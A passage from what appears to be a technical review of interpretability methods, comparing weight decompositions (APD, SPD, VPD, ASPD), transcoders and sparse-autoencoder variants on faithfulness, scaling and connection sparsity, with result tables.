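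A decomposition could get around this by adding two more pieces that together multiply by −245, which would correct the sum, and marking them as unimportant on every input. The VPD paper describes an extreme case, in which each training input has its own component and one unused component makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition is a lookup table of the training data, yet its faithfulness loss is zero.

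The random and adversarial ablations rule it out. If an adversary switched on only the −245 correction, the layer would multiply its input by −240 instead of 5.

A similar trick could hide a skipped step. In the Boolean network, one piece of the first layer's output matrix could write the final answer and another could write its exact negative, so the two would cancel in the sum. If the importance network kept only the first piece, and only on the four "true" inputs, the second layer would seem unnecessary. The importance network would then be computing the AND, but nobody reads that network or counts it in L0. Ablations would expose this too, because switching the second piece back on would erase the answer.

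So the ablations matter at least as much as the sum, and VPD is only partly robust to them. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.83 against an adversary with 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 25 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit interference from parts the network hardly uses, but they do not have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

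There is better evidence that the ablations prevent feature splitting in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many possible pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas PLTs and CLTs used nearly all their features whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000. Like VPD, SPD left spare pieces unused, using only two of the 20 available for a 2×2 identity matrix.

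A method can still choose the wrong parts. In a toy network where 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, APD divided the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that act together as a single component. Both methods train their components to add up to the same matrix, so checking the sum doesn't show which is right. The SPD paper argues that APD had the wrong setting for the number of active components.

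### How far has it scaled?

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers, beginning with a two-layer attention-only network that finds an earlier copy of a marker and predicts the token that came after it. The true mechanism has two steps, and SPD recovered both. The decomposition's predictions almost exactly matched the original network's, and its components summed almost exactly to the original weights. Yet the KL divergence between the original and decomposed attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. The first-layer difference may come mostly from positions that do not affect the answer, but it shows that matching weights and outputs does not guarantee matching intermediate steps.

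Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Most of the network is unnecessary for two sentences, and they warn that training can use the spare components to build a new, smaller circuit. To counter this, they decompose only a random subset of layers on each training step, so the decomposed layers have to work with original ones. Bridging losses use a similar idea. The resulting decomposition had 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them in the original weights made the model much less likely to name one athlete's sport and hardly affected the other sentence.

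VPD split 24 weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use and 205 mattered on an average token. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. That is a large loss, but VPD decomposes both the MLPs and attention, while transcoders don't decompose attention.

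The largest models so far required giving up the sum. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Their method, ASPD, approximates a matrix's output as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if a matching SAE feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares $\hat{y}$ with the matrix's true output and includes neither the faithfulness loss nor the ablations. The formula is nearly that of a MOLT with rank-one transforms, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework. By the standards of APD and SPD, this is a substitute for the matrix and not a division of it.

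ASPD's components are much easier to interpret than VPD's. In one test, a language model had to find the odd one out among five examples, where guessing scores 0.20. ASPD scored 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen, while VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap partly to VPD's training signal, which comes from the end of the network, many layers after the matrix. But adding a loss at the matrix's own output raised VPD's scores only to 0.25 and 0.24, so the distant training signal explains at most part of the gap.

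Cao and colleagues also added the faithfulness and ablation losses to their transcoder version, and most scores got worse. Those scores measured readability, variety and the precision of edits, none of which shows whether the components match the original mechanism. However, the editing results do show some connection to the real weights. Subtracting selected components from the matrix in Qwen affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as subtracting the same number at random. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

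### Fewer connections, or the right ones?

A graph with few connections is easier to read but can still be inaccurate. One informal experiment built sparse connections into a replacement model for the six-layer Pythia-70m, replacing the MLPs with CLTs and using SAEs for the attention outputs. A fixed weight connects any two features and depends on what the earlier one writes and what the later one reads. Training determined which of these weights to keep and set the rest to zero on every input.

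Because such a model might reproduce the activations by a different mechanism, the researcher also ran the same dictionaries in the ordinary way during training, on the original model's activations, and added a loss to keep the two versions similar. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, features and connections were often interpretable, but the researcher expected clear benefits only below about 20. Reconstruction was poor even with every connection in place, partly because errors compounded and many features never became active.

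In some cases, feature splitting hid the direction the network was using. For example, a later feature might depend on whether the text mentions an animal, while the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats. The later feature then needs a connection to each of them, and perhaps to hundreds more. A penalty on connections cannot restore the missing "animal" direction, and it might remove the rarer connections, leaving a simpler graph in which the later feature depends on cats but not on lizards. Adding an "animal" feature alongside the specific ones would make the SAE count part of the same activation twice, so the reconstruction loss discourages it.

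A penalty on connections can also reward skipped computation. In a faithful CLT for the Boolean network, the second-layer feature has four connections, one to each first-layer feature it reads. The CLT that skips the step has no active second-layer features, so it needs no connections. A PLT could also avoid the penalty if a late feature read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ directly, because the Pythia experiment let every feature read the network's initial input without counting that as a connection.

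*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for measuring how sparse the connections between two SAEs are. It ranks the connections by their estimated effect, keeps only the strongest, and measures how much the model's predictions change. The original layers still perform the computation between the SAEs. Repeating this for different numbers of connections gives a curve, and the area under it is the absolute score, where lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

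They used the benchmark to test Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features from earlier layers plus some new ones. A concept that persists in the residual stream can then remain a single feature. On a four-layer toy language model, Staircase SAEs lowered the relative score by about 60% across MLP blocks and 63% across whole transformer blocks, compared with ordinary TopK SAEs. The table shows the results for whole transformer blocks, along with the number of possible connections, which follows from the dictionary sizes.

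| Transformer block | Possible connections, relative to TopK | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 7% lower | 53% lower |
| 2 | 6 times | 65% higher | 73% lower |
| 3 | 12 times | 107% higher | 83% lower |
| 4 | 20 times | 126% higher | 89% lower |

The larger dictionaries account for almost all of the improvement. In the second block, the absolute score is 1.65 times that of TopK. Dividing by six gives 0.27, which matches the reported 73% reduction, and the same arithmetic reproduces the other rows. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features can improve the relative score. Across MLP blocks, the absolute score fell by 19% overall, but only because of a large improvement in the first block.

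On GPT-2 small, the relative score was 38.7% lower. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 features from each type, people preferred each type about equally often, so Staircase SAEs do not seem to make features harder to read. Jacobian SAEs lowered the score by 8.5% across MLPs, with gains only in the two middle layers. None of these scores measures whether a connection is real. For example, an SAE that merged "Dallas" with "Texas" would need fewer connections and might score better.

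### What holds by construction

Only some of these designs guarantee anything about the original computation, and none guarantees that its parts are the right ones.

| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian and Staircase SAEs | The original layers compute the effect of one feature on another | Which features exist, and how much of the activations they capture |
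| SPD and VPD | With every component on, the weights are the original's (exactly in VPD, approximately in SPD) | How to divide the weights, and which components matter on an input |
| ASPD | Nothing about the matrix it approximates | The components and when they are active |
| Sparsely connected CLTs | The attention patterns are the original's | The MLP computation and all the connections |

The first two designs are therefore safer starting points if the main concern is that a substitute might use its own mechanism, but they explain less of the computation. Jacobian SAEs show that one feature affects another, but the MLP's neurons still carry out the computation between them. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that VPD's graphs similarly show how strongly one component influences another without giving the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph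 alone. A transcoder does provide such a function, so researchers still have reason to repair transcoders.
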